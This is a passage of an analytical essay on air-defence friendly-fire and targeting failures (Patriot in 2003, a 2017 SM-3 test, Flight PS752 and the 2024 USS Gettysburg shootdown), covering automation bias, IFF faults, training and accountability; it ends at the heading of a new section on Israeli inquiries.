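The claim largely holds for slow ballistic missiles, but it does little to excuse the friendly fire. The crew who shot down the Tornado were not engaging a ballistic missile, and the criteria for anti-radiation missiles could have been tightened without losing any of the nine interceptions. The F/A-18 case did involve a trade-off, because a crew who paused to check every ballistic missile track might have let a missile through. The Army conceded in an internal information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom*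 (2003), that training problems and poor links between systems may have contributed to the friendly fire.

### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the resulting study. His team read the board of inquiry reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

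*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports their results. (MANPRINT was the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The explanation starts with the designers, who automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody worked out what those tasks were, or whether people could do them. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misidentified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem and trainers did not teach crews about it.

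Patriot's apparent success in 1991 led the Army to treat automatic mode as the normal way to fight, although it had at first told crews not to use it. It also taught crews to trust the system "without question". Hawley calls the result automation misuse, and more specifically automation bias.

The Army also assumed that a more automated weapon needed less skill, so after 1991 it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley argues that such a weapon needs more skill. An operator who rarely intervenes gets little practice, loses track of the situation and then has to understand it within seconds. To step in correctly, the operator must also know how the computer reaches its conclusions. American policy required "positive human control", but nobody defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

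Crews practised set routines until they could perform them quickly. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing reported by Government Executive, 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to follow everything else in the sky.

Hawley had warned of much of this in a 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. It went unpublished until the Army Research Laboratory issued a version in 2005, so the exactness of the prediction cannot be checked from the public record. But the RAF Board independently reached the same conclusion about training, and the Defense Science Board agreed that operators had too little control.

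*Machine Failing* argues that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer, and that the remedy was to involve users while the software was still in development. This fits the Tornado case, where the crew that shot the aircraft down had no wider air picture. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because Alpha's officers held fire and a tactical director who better understood automatic mode might have given a different order. Hawley agrees that users should be involved earlier, and complains that the Army tests most systems when they are nearly finished, too late to change the basic design.

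### What the Army changed

In October 2004, Hawley's team made two main recommendations: that the Army redesign the operators' role and the chain of command so that soldiers, rather than the computer, made the decision to fire, and that it reconsider how much expertise a crew needed. The laboratory followed with detailed reports on design and training, and helped test a software update meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq.

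In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley wrote that prudent use would require users to accept that the system can be wrong and to learn from experience when to trust it. Crews also need long, practical training with difficult cases, and developers need to test designs with real users early enough to change them.

By then the Army had met part of the first requirement. It had accepted that Patriot was not always right, had added checks to the chain of command, and was teaching trainees to question the computer's target identification, with incidents like those in Iraq as examples. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

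Hawley found much less progress on expertise. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it had added most of the new material to old courses. Its personnel system still moved soldiers on before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make mistakes like those of 2003, especially in unscripted situations they had not trained for.

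## Two failures traced to one operator's mistake: a 2017 missile test and Flight PS752

The RAF's Board of Inquiry listed eight contributory factors for the loss of one Tornado, but the explanations for two later failures were much shorter. In June 2017 an American interceptor self-destructed during a test, reportedly because a sailor had pressed the wrong button. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board, and Iran attributed this to human error. In both cases an operator probably did make the mistake described, but it is harder to explain why one mistake was enough to cause the failure.

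### The interceptor that destroyed itself

On 22 June 2017 the destroyer USS John Paul Jones fired an SM-3 Block IIA interceptor at a ballistic missile target. The Navy's SM-3 destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them above the atmosphere. Raytheon was developing the Block IIA version for the United States and Japan, and the new version had hit its target in a test that February. In the June test, the interceptor exploded before reaching its target.

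A person familiar with the test told Military Times that a tactical datalink controller, the sailor who manages encrypted data exchanges between ships and aircraft, had accidentally identified the target as friendly. According to The War Zone's *Report Says Missile Defense Test Failed Because Sailor Pushed The Wrong Button*, which retells a Defense News story, the button labels a target as hostile or friendly, and pressing "friendly" sent the interceptor a data-link message to end the engagement, which it did by self-destructing.

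A crew who realise they have fired at a friendly aircraft need to stop the missile quickly, and an automatic abort when they relabel the target saves them from looking for another control. The Army's board on the 2003 Karbala shootdown wanted to reprimand an officer for not aborting in time. But this design uses the same label to describe the target and to control the weapon, so a sailor who was only managing data could override a system that was right and destroy an interceptor without meaning to.

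The Missile Defense Agency, which develops and tests these weapons for the Pentagon, never explicitly said in public that a sailor's error caused the failed test. Its director, Lieutenant General Sam Greaves, said that the interceptor and the Aegis system "have been eliminated as the potential root cause", and did not comment on the sailor. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017) attributes the finding of sailor error to the agency, which goes further than Greaves did. The explanation combines his official statement with an anonymous account that blames the sailor. The two fit together well, but neither is a published finding of cause.

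Ruling out Aegis probably meant that its software had worked as its designers intended, as it had on the Vincennes. Thomas Karako, a missile-defence expert at CSIS, a Washington research institute, was relieved that "this wasn't a technology issue". That was fair as a comment on the interceptor, but a console that lets a crew in combat destroy their own interceptor with one wrong press is a technology issue.

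The sailor would probably have caught the mistake if the computer had warned that an interceptor was already chasing that target and asked for confirmation of the change. The computer could also have compared the new label with the track, since an object on a ballistic path is not a friendly aircraft. A prompt would take a second or two to answer when the target really is friendly. That delay might matter for a missile fired at a nearby jet, but hardly for an SM-3, whose targets carry no crew. On this evidence, the missing check was mainly a design fault. The operator would bear more of the blame if there was a prompt and the sailor clicked through it, but none of the three accounts addresses that possibility.

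Greaves made his statement during the review, which CSIS's page, last modified in June 2018, still describes as ongoing. None of these accounts reports a final finding or mentions a change to the console.

### Flight PS752: 45 seconds from detection to launch

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It was retaliating for the American drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected a counterstrike, so the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of the armed forces responsible for defending the regime, went on its highest alert and positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran.

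One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars, a crew of three or four and missiles that reach 12 to 16 kilometres. It stood west of the capital, in the path of flights from Imam Khomeini International Airport, which stayed open. Flight PS752, a Boeing 737 of Ukraine International Airlines, took off at 06:12. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) gives these times, accurate to about three seconds:

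| Tehran time | Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | 0 | The operator detects a target |
| 06:14:21 | 25 | The operator tries to report it to the Coordination Center |
| 06:14:41 | 45 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:59 | 63 | The missile's fuse activates near the aircraft |
| 06:15:11 | 75 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | 267 | The aircraft hits the ground |

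The IRGC's aerospace commander, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had 10 seconds to decide. But by Iran's own timeline, 20 seconds passed just between the attempted report and the first launch. The operator then waited half a minute before firing the second missile, so the second launch was a separate decision after seeing that the target was still flying.

### The 107-degree error

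A launcher's radar measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle, so the system has to know which way the vehicle is facing to display a compass direction. According to the Iranian investigators, the crew moved the launcher and did not correctly realign it with north, so every direction on the display was 107 degrees too high.

The airliner was south-east of the launcher, on a bearing of 143 degrees. The operator saw it at:

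143 + 107 = 250 degrees

That is west-south-west, towards Iraq. The aircraft was flying north-west, on a course of 309 degrees, which became:

309 + 107 − 360 = 56 degrees

The display therefore showed an object coming from the direction of Iraq and heading north-east towards Tehran. The text of the Iranian report gives the false course as 52 degrees, but Binnie (2020), in the defence magazine Janes, points out that the report's map gives 56, which matches the sum. Iran's final report, issued in March 2021, puts the misalignment at 105 degrees, a difference too small to matter here.

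The error rotated the whole picture without distorting it. The airliner was approaching the launcher, and a correctly aligned display would also have shown it approaching. Missile experts consulted for Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) said the misalignment should not have changed the airliner's apparent speed or hidden its climb. A cruise missile nearing its target does not normally behave like an airliner climbing away from a runway. How clearly this launcher displayed height is unknown, so the operator may have had less information than the Vincennes's crew, who had correct height readings.

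The operator expected an attack. Hajizadeh said the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and had warned every unit. Crews of such launchers also know that an attacker usually tries to destroy them first. A false bearing towards Iraq fitted this expectation.

### The lost message and the launch without permission

The operator was supposed to report the target to a Coordination Center, which would verify it and decide whether to give the order to fire. The Iranian investigators found that the report did not get through. Binnie suggests that if it had, the centre might have noticed the alignment error, because it had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier. In fact, the airport tower gave the take-off clearance, and the military's own approval, for starting the engines, came about 20 minutes before the failed message. Binnie's argument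 still holds, because someone in the air-defence organisation had recently approved a departure from that airport. It is less certain that this was the office the operator was calling, because Iran has not explained where the launcher's immediate command fitted into the system.

Hajizadeh blamed the lost message on an overloaded network or jamming. Neither Tehran's military prosecutor nor Global Affairs Canada found solid evidence of jamming, and Global Affairs Canada thought overload was more likely. It also noted that an outage should have affected other launchers, but Iran has not reported problems at any others. It could not confirm that the operator tried to call at all.

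Under Iranian procedure, an operator who could not reach the centre, and so had no order to fire, was not authorised to fire. This is stricter than the American practice of letting a cut-off battery fight on under its last rules, and following it would have saved the airliner. The investigators described the rule as another layer of error prevention. But the launcher evidently did not need a signal from headquarters to fire, so the rule depended entirely on the operator obeying it.

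### "Human error" and the Canadian reply

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then announced that its forces had fired "due to human error". In their July 2020 report, the investigators described a chain of four events: the misalignment, the failed communication, the wrong identification and the launch without an order. They wrote that the aircraft would not have been hit if any one of these had not occurred.

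A footnote defines human error as "a human action with unintended consequence". That is broad enough to cover leaving the airport open, although the investigators apply it to the alignment procedure. In their opening remarks, they also explain that punishing individuals does not prevent accidents, because whatever led those people to make the error remains in place for the next ones. This is a good reason to examine the IRGC's training, supervision and communications. The final report, however, treated military matters as outside its scope and left them to the armed forces. Its statement of cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021), begins with the launch of the two missiles.

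Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents. Its forensic team used public evidence and classified intelligence, but had no access to the site, the launcher or the witnesses. The team agreed with more of Iran's account than the angry opening message from the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, suggests, and the dispute is over what Iran left out. The team found that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, that nothing contradicted the claim that he fired without permission, and that there was no evidence that anyone had planned the attack.

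The clearest omission is that the airspace stayed open. Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying flights from Tehran as "low" and that of flights crossing the Iraqi border as "very high". Controllers stopped using four air routes near the border at about 05:15, but around Tehran the only precaution was that the military had to approve each departure. Iran issued no warning to airlines before PS752 left. US regulators had barred American carriers from Tehran's airspace at 03:40, but Ukraine was not on the distribution list for that notice. Iran's final report faulted the airline for not following events on social media, but acknowledged that no other airline with departures that day had imposed restrictions either. It also said that the military had reassessed the risk after the aircraft was lost and still concluded that the flight had been safe to operate.

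Global Affairs Canada is less certain about the command failures. Iran says that the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54 and left it on standby until 06:07, five minutes before PS752 took off. The Canadian team doubted this because a unit on the highest alert was unlikely to sit inactive for an hour, and such a short move would not normally require a new alignment. It thought the launcher had probably been operating for six hours. Nine airliners left the airport in that period, four of them after the supposed move. If the crew reported these airliners as targets from the south-west, the crew's superiors had repeated chances to notice that something was wrong.

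That is an inference from procedure, and the published report cites no record of such a conversation. This account also doesn't explain why an operator who fired at PS752 within 45 seconds would have let several airliners on similar paths go by. Perhaps headquarters had identified those flights for him and could not be reached for this one. In Iran's simpler version, PS752 was the first departure the crew saw after switching to operational mode. That would not absolve the commanders, who would have let a recently moved launcher become operational beside an international airport without anyone checking its alignment.

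The launcher's recorders might settle the question, but Iran has not given outside investigators access to them. It also let bulldozers clear the crash site within hours, before foreign representatives could examine the wreckage where it fell. Iran's own investigators say they had all the access they needed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* describes the board's role as reviewing what Iran released and monitoring progress. The board disagreed with the decision to exclude the military from the inquiry.

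### What would have caught it

The crew had several ways to check the alignment. Near a busy airport, for example, they could easily have compared an airliner on the display with its known position. Iran says that an alignment procedure existed and that someone failed to follow it, so this looks like an operator's fault, though a second person should have verified the result. The published accounts concentrate on one man and contain almost nothing about the rest of the crew. The team in Canada had information, which it could not confirm, that he may have been an instructor on the Tor, which would make inexperience a poor explanation.

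The target's climb was another clue, but some of the usual aids may not have worked. Russian IFF equipment may use a different radio band from civilian transponders. If so, the launcher could not have read the airliner's reply even though its transponder was working. Nobody outside Iran knows whether this launcher had such equipment. The launcher should have had a television camera, which might have shown the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark, though the glow near the horizon could have interfered. If the radios were incompatible, planners could have known about this design fault before they parked the launcher near an airport.

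Telling the crew that an airliner was about to take off would have been a more dependable check. The military approved each departure so that its air defences would not mistake the aircraft for a threat. This works only if the missile crews are told, and Iran has produced no evidence that this crew was. Some countries with older systems mark civilian air lanes on their radar displays by hand, which needs no network. The failure was in procedure, at a level above the operator.

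Designers could also have enforced the permission rule with a launcher that would not fire until headquarters released it. That would have stopped this launch, but it would also have left the crew defenceless whenever the network failed, which is most likely during a real attack. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot in 2003 had a similar drawback. Closing the airspace would also have protected the passengers even if the crew had made all the same mistakes, and it would not have weakened the defence. Iran may have kept the airspace open to preserve secrecy before the missiles left for Iraq at 02:00, but that reason no longer applied four hours later, when airliners were still taking off.

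### Prosecutions and international proceedings

Iran initially charged six people. By June 2020 three were on bail and three in detention, and the military prosecutor later announced ten indictments without publishing the names or the evidence. In April 2023 Iran's judiciary announced that a court had sentenced all ten to prison, with by far the longest term for the commander of the launcher. The court thus placed most of the responsibility on those operating the launcher, as the official finding had.

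Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have pursued Iran as a state, requesting arbitration in December 2022 under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation. The two sides did not organise the arbitration within six months, so the four countries went to the International Court of Justice. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Asked to Open Case Against Iran over Downing of Flight*, they claim that Iran did not take all practicable measures to prevent the destruction of the aircraft and did not investigate it properly. An operator's mistake does not rebut either claim, since a state can fail to prevent an error as well as a crime. Iran objected that the court could not hear the case, and the four states replied in May 2025.

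They opened a separate case before the Council of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, in January 2024, alleging that Iran broke the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The Council decided in March 2025 that it had jurisdiction. Iran appealed to the same court a month later (International Court of Justice, 2025), and the appeal paused the ICAO case. In its application, Iran (2025) wrote that its forces had shot the aircraft down "in error during a period of heightened military alert".

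The four states filed their written reply to the appeal on 27 March 2026. As of August 2026, *The Case Timeline*, a chronology by the victims' families' group PS752 Justice, listed no ruling from the court in either case. It also recorded that, after a campaign by the families, the ICAO Council amended the rules on accident investigations to reduce conflicts of interest and make investigations more independent. The amendment takes effect in November 2028.

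## USS Gettysburg, 2024: a friendly fighter taken for a missile

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters that were about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew thought the jets were Houthi anti-ship missiles. The first missile destroyed its target just after the two airmen ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other jet. Rescuers recovered both airmen, who had no major injuries. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who had misread correct data, the Gettysburg's crew were working with several faulty systems. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* nevertheless describes the ship's Aegis system as one of the most modern in service.

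The Navy released its 152-page investigation, heavily redacted, on 4 December 2025. According to Marine Corps Times, Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the investigation. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), by an Indian Air Force officer, uses the investigation to construct a chronology in Zulu time, which is three hours behind Yemen. In that chronology, the Gettysburg fired late in the evening on 21 December.

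### From the strike on Yemen to the second launch

The Truman's group entered the Red Sea on 14 December, and the Gettysburg joined it there on the 18th. Three days later the carrier launched its first attack on Houthi positions in Yemen. Fighters to protect the ships took off at 16:49, an E-2D Hawkeye radar plane at 17:11 and the strike aircraft at 18:17. Two minutes before the strike aircraft left, the Gettysburg reported that it had lost Link 16, the data link through which the group shared its tracks. The link stayed down until just after 21:00.

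The Houthis hit back sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. At 18:21 the radar plane's crew reported three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away, and later tracked eight more threats. Commanders sent some of the returning strike jets to hunt drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this "surprised" him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. At 21:09 two ships each fired an SM-2, the Navy's standard air-defence missile, at an incoming missile. By 21:51 all the strike aircraft were back. The radar plane, two fighter patrols and some F/A-18s carrying fuel for other jets were still in the air.

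As these last aircraft returned, a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information centre and a helicopter was approaching the cruiser's deck. At 23:23 the crew detected two incoming tracks. The leading jet, a tanker that had recently refuelled the jet behind it, was at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. At 23:24 the cruiser announced by radio that it was engaging, and fired at the leading jet in what the crew took to be self-defence. About 40 seconds later it fired at the second jet, five miles behind. Marine Corps Times puts both launches about a minute later than these times.

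The first jet's crew had been looking for a drone and thought the missile was meant for it, until the missile turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion, called mayday and tried to outrun the next missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the pilot, with a hand on the ejection handle, said, "Give it one more second." The missile's motor burned out about five seconds before it passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet.

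This missile probably missed. The airmen said it kept correcting its course towards them. The Washington Times (2025) writes that it "deactivated" before impact. If it did, somebody aboard the cruiser might have aborted it, but none of the other accounts mentions an abort.

Nobody had warned the helicopter's crew either. According to Shukla, the first launch flooded their night-vision goggles with light. The cruiser waved them off to its left side, then fired the second missile while they were still close.

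### Calls to stop

The group operated under "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgement unless a superior forbids it. The Gettysburg ran the group's air and missile defence, so its captain could fire without asking permission. The officers who could overrule him were on the carrier.

At 23:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly forces, on what the crew had labelled a missile. Then someone called over a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ writes that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, who was supervising the fight for the strike group, gave no order to stop.

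The cruiser fired at the second jet about 40 seconds after the first launch. To prevent the second launch, someone on the carrier would have had to recognise the mistake, reach the right circuit and make the cruiser's crew understand within that time. After the second launch, only a "hold fire" order could have helped, because a "cease fire" does not affect missiles already in flight.

The cruiser's crew also targeted a third F/A-18, and the five minutes of silence matter more in its case. The crew did not fire at it, but the published accounts do not explain why. Command by negation let the crew react quickly to real missiles, but it also meant that a supervisor could intervene only after they had fired the first shot.

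### What each fault hid from the crew

The Gettysburg's IFF used Mode 5, the encrypted successor to the Mode 4 system that failed to protect the Tornado in 2003. It had been failing intermittently for weeks, and Shukla reports an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the watch officer's log for the preceding week. The display sometimes kept old replies or showed no Mode 5 replies at all, and the system sometimes did not match replies with tracks from other sensors. An aircraft could therefore answer correctly and still look to the operator as if it had not.

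The fault also weakened a safeguard in the weapon. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system automatically queries every target before launching a missile and blocks the launch if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If the reply doesn't reach the computer, the system permits the shot, and a crew who trust the check may take this as further evidence that the target is hostile.

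Eyer was writing in early 2025, before the Navy released its report, and relied on unnamed sources who knew parts of the story. They told him that the software linking IFF to the rest of Aegis had reached the ship with faults that nobody had disclosed to the crew. They said three kinds of message were getting stuck in it: Mode 5 replies, electronic-warfare reports and the identity and position reports that aircraft send over Link 16. The Navy later confirmed an IFF software fault, but the public accounts of its report do not describe this one in the same detail. If Eyer's sources were right, three apparently separate ways of recognising a friendly jet depended on one program, so finding no friendly sign in any of them was much weaker evidence that an aircraft was not friendly than it seemed.

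Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when the cruiser fired, but it was still unreliable. Eyer had heard that the jet was not transmitting on the link at the time, but the evidence in the report suggests the fault was more likely on the ship. All the strike aircraft had working links when they took off, investigators listed a problem with the link's identity messages among the Gettysburg's deficiencies, and someone on the strike group's staff could see blue symbols. The staff may have got the identification from IFF rather than Link 16, so the symbols do not establish what the jet was transmitting.

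Another network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. Eyer writes that it was down on the Gettysburg, that the crew had not reported this, and that a working network would have eliminated any chance of friendly fire. The last claim is too strong, because one of the recorded IFF faults was a failure to match replies with this network's tracks. The network could therefore have tracked the jets accurately without identifying them as friendly.

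The crew routinely shut off much of the cruiser's main radar coverage while a helicopter lands, because the beam can harm the aircraft. According to Eyer, at least one operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet that was later shot down before the coverage was shut off. When the radar picked the jet up again, the label "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming anti-ship missile, replaced the earlier identification. The crew had restored the coverage only shortly before they fired, so they would have seen objects appear with little history and already fairly close, as a missile does when it comes over the horizon.

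From its height, the radar plane could normally follow aircraft that a ship had lost, but its radar also had problems that night. The available accounts do not include details of the fault, so it is unclear whether the plane's crew lost the two jets or could still have identified them if the Gettysburg had asked.

### What the new watch believed

Sailors in the combat information centre saw the IFF system fail five times in the five hours before the shooting and reset it each time. Nobody reported these failures up the chain of command, although the strike group's standing orders required every ship to have "fully operable IFF systems". The new watch did not know about the failures.

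Shukla quotes a Navy definition of a reportable "casualty" that may explain part of this silence. It covers equipment that a crew cannot repair within 48 hours. An IFF set that works again after a reset does not meet that definition, however often it fails. A sailor could have treated each failure as a minor fault that was already fixed, even though the repeated failures made the system useless as proof that an aircraft was hostile.

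Some of the crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the two returning jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". According to Eyer, the ships had orders to shoot at anything "not positively identified as friendly", so an unknown aircraft was a permitted target, as under the weapons free status described earlier.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the two mistaken beliefs could reinforce each other. Let m be the share of incoming tracks that are missiles, and f the share of friendly jets whose reply does not appear on the display. Missiles never give a valid reply. The chance that a track without one is a missile is then:

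m ÷ (m + (1 − m) × f)

Suppose a ship receives no reply from 1% of friendly jets when IFF works and from 50% when it is faulty. Suppose also that a crew who think nearly all the jets have landed expect 90% of incoming tracks to be missiles, while a crew who know several jets are still due expect 20%.

| What the crew believe about friendly aircraft | They think IFF works | They know IFF is faulty |
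|---|---|---|
| Nearly all have landed | 99.9% | 95% |
| Several are still due back | 96% | 33% |

With these figures, correcting either belief alone would have left the crew at least 95% sure they were looking at a missile. They would have had strong reason to doubt it only if they had known both that IFF was failing and that jets were on their way home. With less extreme figures, correcting one belief would have helped more, but the remaining false belief would still have led the crew to overestimate the chance of a missile.

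According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. That criticism is fair to the extent that the crew treated a missing IFF reply as proof. But this was automation bias only if they ignored contrary evidence, and sailors who had just come on watch could not have considered a fault that nobody had told them about. The criticism applies more to those who reset the IFF that evening and did not tell the next watch.

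People in the room had evidence that the jet was friendly, but it did not reach the captain in a form he could use. The Navy calls this a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough to correct a superior. Eyer gives three examples. The operator who had seen the Mode 5 reply did not stop the engagement. A second operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer, a fault the Navy's engineers had known about since 2021. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it often or loudly enough to get through.

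The second operator's case is partly a design failure. Sending a report by button is reasonable on a noisy watch, and the operator may not have known that the report had reached no one. A spoken warning would still have been a sensible precaution when the ship was about to fire a missile.

### Seven days out of forty-five

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. A planned ten-day exercise at sea for the whole group was cut to two days because the American east coast had too few refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that they had to "move down the list" of training events, with no time to try again when something did not work.

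This mattered more for the Gettysburg than it would have for most ships because the cruiser controlled the missiles that defended the group's ships, while a commander on the carrier controlled the fighters. The commander and the cruiser's crew therefore had to agree on where fighters would fly, where missiles could engage, and how returning aircraft would identify themselves.

The Gettysburg took no part in planning the strike on Yemen. The carrier's air wing had written an air-defence plan that the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved, and not every unit received it. Shukla reports that the cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones that fighters and missiles would share. Members of the watch did not understand when the strike would happen or how the aircraft would return. Some strike jets were then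 given a new task, which changed the plan.

Communication did not make up for this, because some radio messages during the aircraft's return went unacknowledged and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. A Business Insider story reprinted by Ubiratã Online adds that people seemed unsure whether the Houthi attack was over, and that fatigue may have contributed. Fatigue is plausible after hours of real missiles and drones, but it does not explain why the ship's plans were incomplete before the fighting began.

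### The finding on the captain and the fault on other ships

Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said it "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* and Task & Purpose both print this wording. TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable", which looks like a copying error, since Breaking Defense and The Washington Times also have "reasonable".

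Investigators looked beyond the minute in which he decided and considered the condition of the ship's IFF and networks and the poor proficiency of watch teams on the ship and in the wider force. They held that he could have understood and reduced both problems. They also wrote that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him, that he had "low situational awareness", and that his team could not help him regain it.

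The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little integrated training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists malfunctions in the IFF and in the radar plane's radar.

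On the day of the release, however, one Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". A second said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, close to the jet's price of roughly $60 million, according to Business Insider. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives and set up an office to bring lessons from such accidents into future training.

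These statements are consistent with the finding on the captain, because a ship can have defective software and a captain who should have known about its symptoms. But the summary is misleading as an explanation of the cause, since someone who read only the summary would expect better training to solve the problem and would not learn that other crews had been going into combat with the same IFF fault.

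There is little public evidence that the repairs work. The officer who described the software fault said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing its backlog of such defects, which suggests that the work was unfinished in December 2025. Friendly-fire losses followed in 2026 over Kuwait and near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that another American aircraft had targeted the F-16 lost near Hormuz, so that loss does not show whether the repairs to warships work.

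### Whether a competent crew would have fired

More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting in and around the Red Sea, and the IFF fault was not confined to the Gettysburg. None of the published accounts mentions another American ship shooting at an American aircraft in that campaign. This suggests that the software fault alone was not enough to cause a shootdown. It is weaker evidence that other crews were better, because they may never have faced the same fault together with a gap in radar coverage, trouble on the radar plane and jets returning after a long attack.

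Business Insider mentions a similar mistake by another navy. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone, which survived only because a technical malfunction made the missiles miss. So a ship in those waters could misidentify a friendly aircraft without the Gettysburg's particular crew or software.

The best comparison is with staff elsewhere in the strike group that night, who recognised the jets as friendly within about a minute of the first launch. At least one person on the carrier had apparently known all along. These people had better information than the cruiser's displays gave, and they did not think missiles were coming at them. Their example shows that the Gettysburg's crew could have learned by radio that the jets were friendly, but not that a crew looking only at the ship's consoles would have worked it out.

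The first jet's speed and height were another clue that it was not a missile. It was flying at 300 knots, or about 154 metres a second, roughly half the speed of an anti-ship missile travelling just below the speed of sound. At 2,000 feet, it was also far higher than a sea-skimming missile. Some cruise missiles fly higher or slower, however, and the speed and height displayed on the cruiser's consoles are not public. The Washington Times quotes the report as finding "multiple data points" that should have marked the aircraft as friendly, but the redactions make it hard to tell how many of these the people deciding had.

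Eyer calls the engagement "inevitable" once the software faults had coincided, but he also writes that the ship might have averted it by following its own procedures. The second judgement fits the evidence better. A competent crew given the same displays, the same sparse briefing and about a minute to decide might well have fired the first missile. But competent crews find out at the start of a watch which equipment is unreliable and which aircraft are still out, and knowing this would have given the crew good reason to call the carrier before firing.

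Much of the failure therefore occurred before 23:23. The captain could have insisted on a proper handover and on reports of every IFF reset, but he could not have repaired software defects that nobody had told him about or given his crew the weeks of joint training they had missed. Investigators had reason to call his decision unreasonable, but their finding is most convincing when read with its second half, about action at multiple levels.

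### What the Navy withheld

Captain John Lucas replaced Hodges in January 2025, about a month after the shootdown. Several outlets write that the Navy "relieved" Hodges, which can mean either a dismissal or an ordinary handover. The Washington Times writes that Hodges had finished a standard two-year tour and notes that the redacted report does not indicate whether the Navy removed him for cause. Eyer writes that it did not, but that Hodges's career was over.

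The Navy removed the names of those responsible, any punishments they received, and many of the report's conclusions from the public version. Breaking Defense found it the most heavily redacted of the four investigations into the Truman's deployment. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The action could range from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification until they requalified to administrative proceedings under military law.

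The reasons for protecting junior sailors' names and the details of a weapon's faults do not obviously apply to the outcome for senior officers. When the Truman collided with a merchant ship two months later, the Navy announced that it had removed the carrier's captain because of a loss of confidence. In the Gettysburg case, nobody outside the Navy can tell whether it disciplined the battle watch captain, who gave no order for almost five minutes, or anyone who had sent the faulty software to the fleet.

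Some of the aircrew's accounts of the night appeared on social media before the report did. Investigators found that these aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent a repetition and little accountability. Vice Admiral George Wikoff publicly accepted blame in his endorsement of the investigation, writing that as fleet commander he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, from both its equipment and its lack of practice.

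## Israeli air defence inquiries, 2024 to 2026

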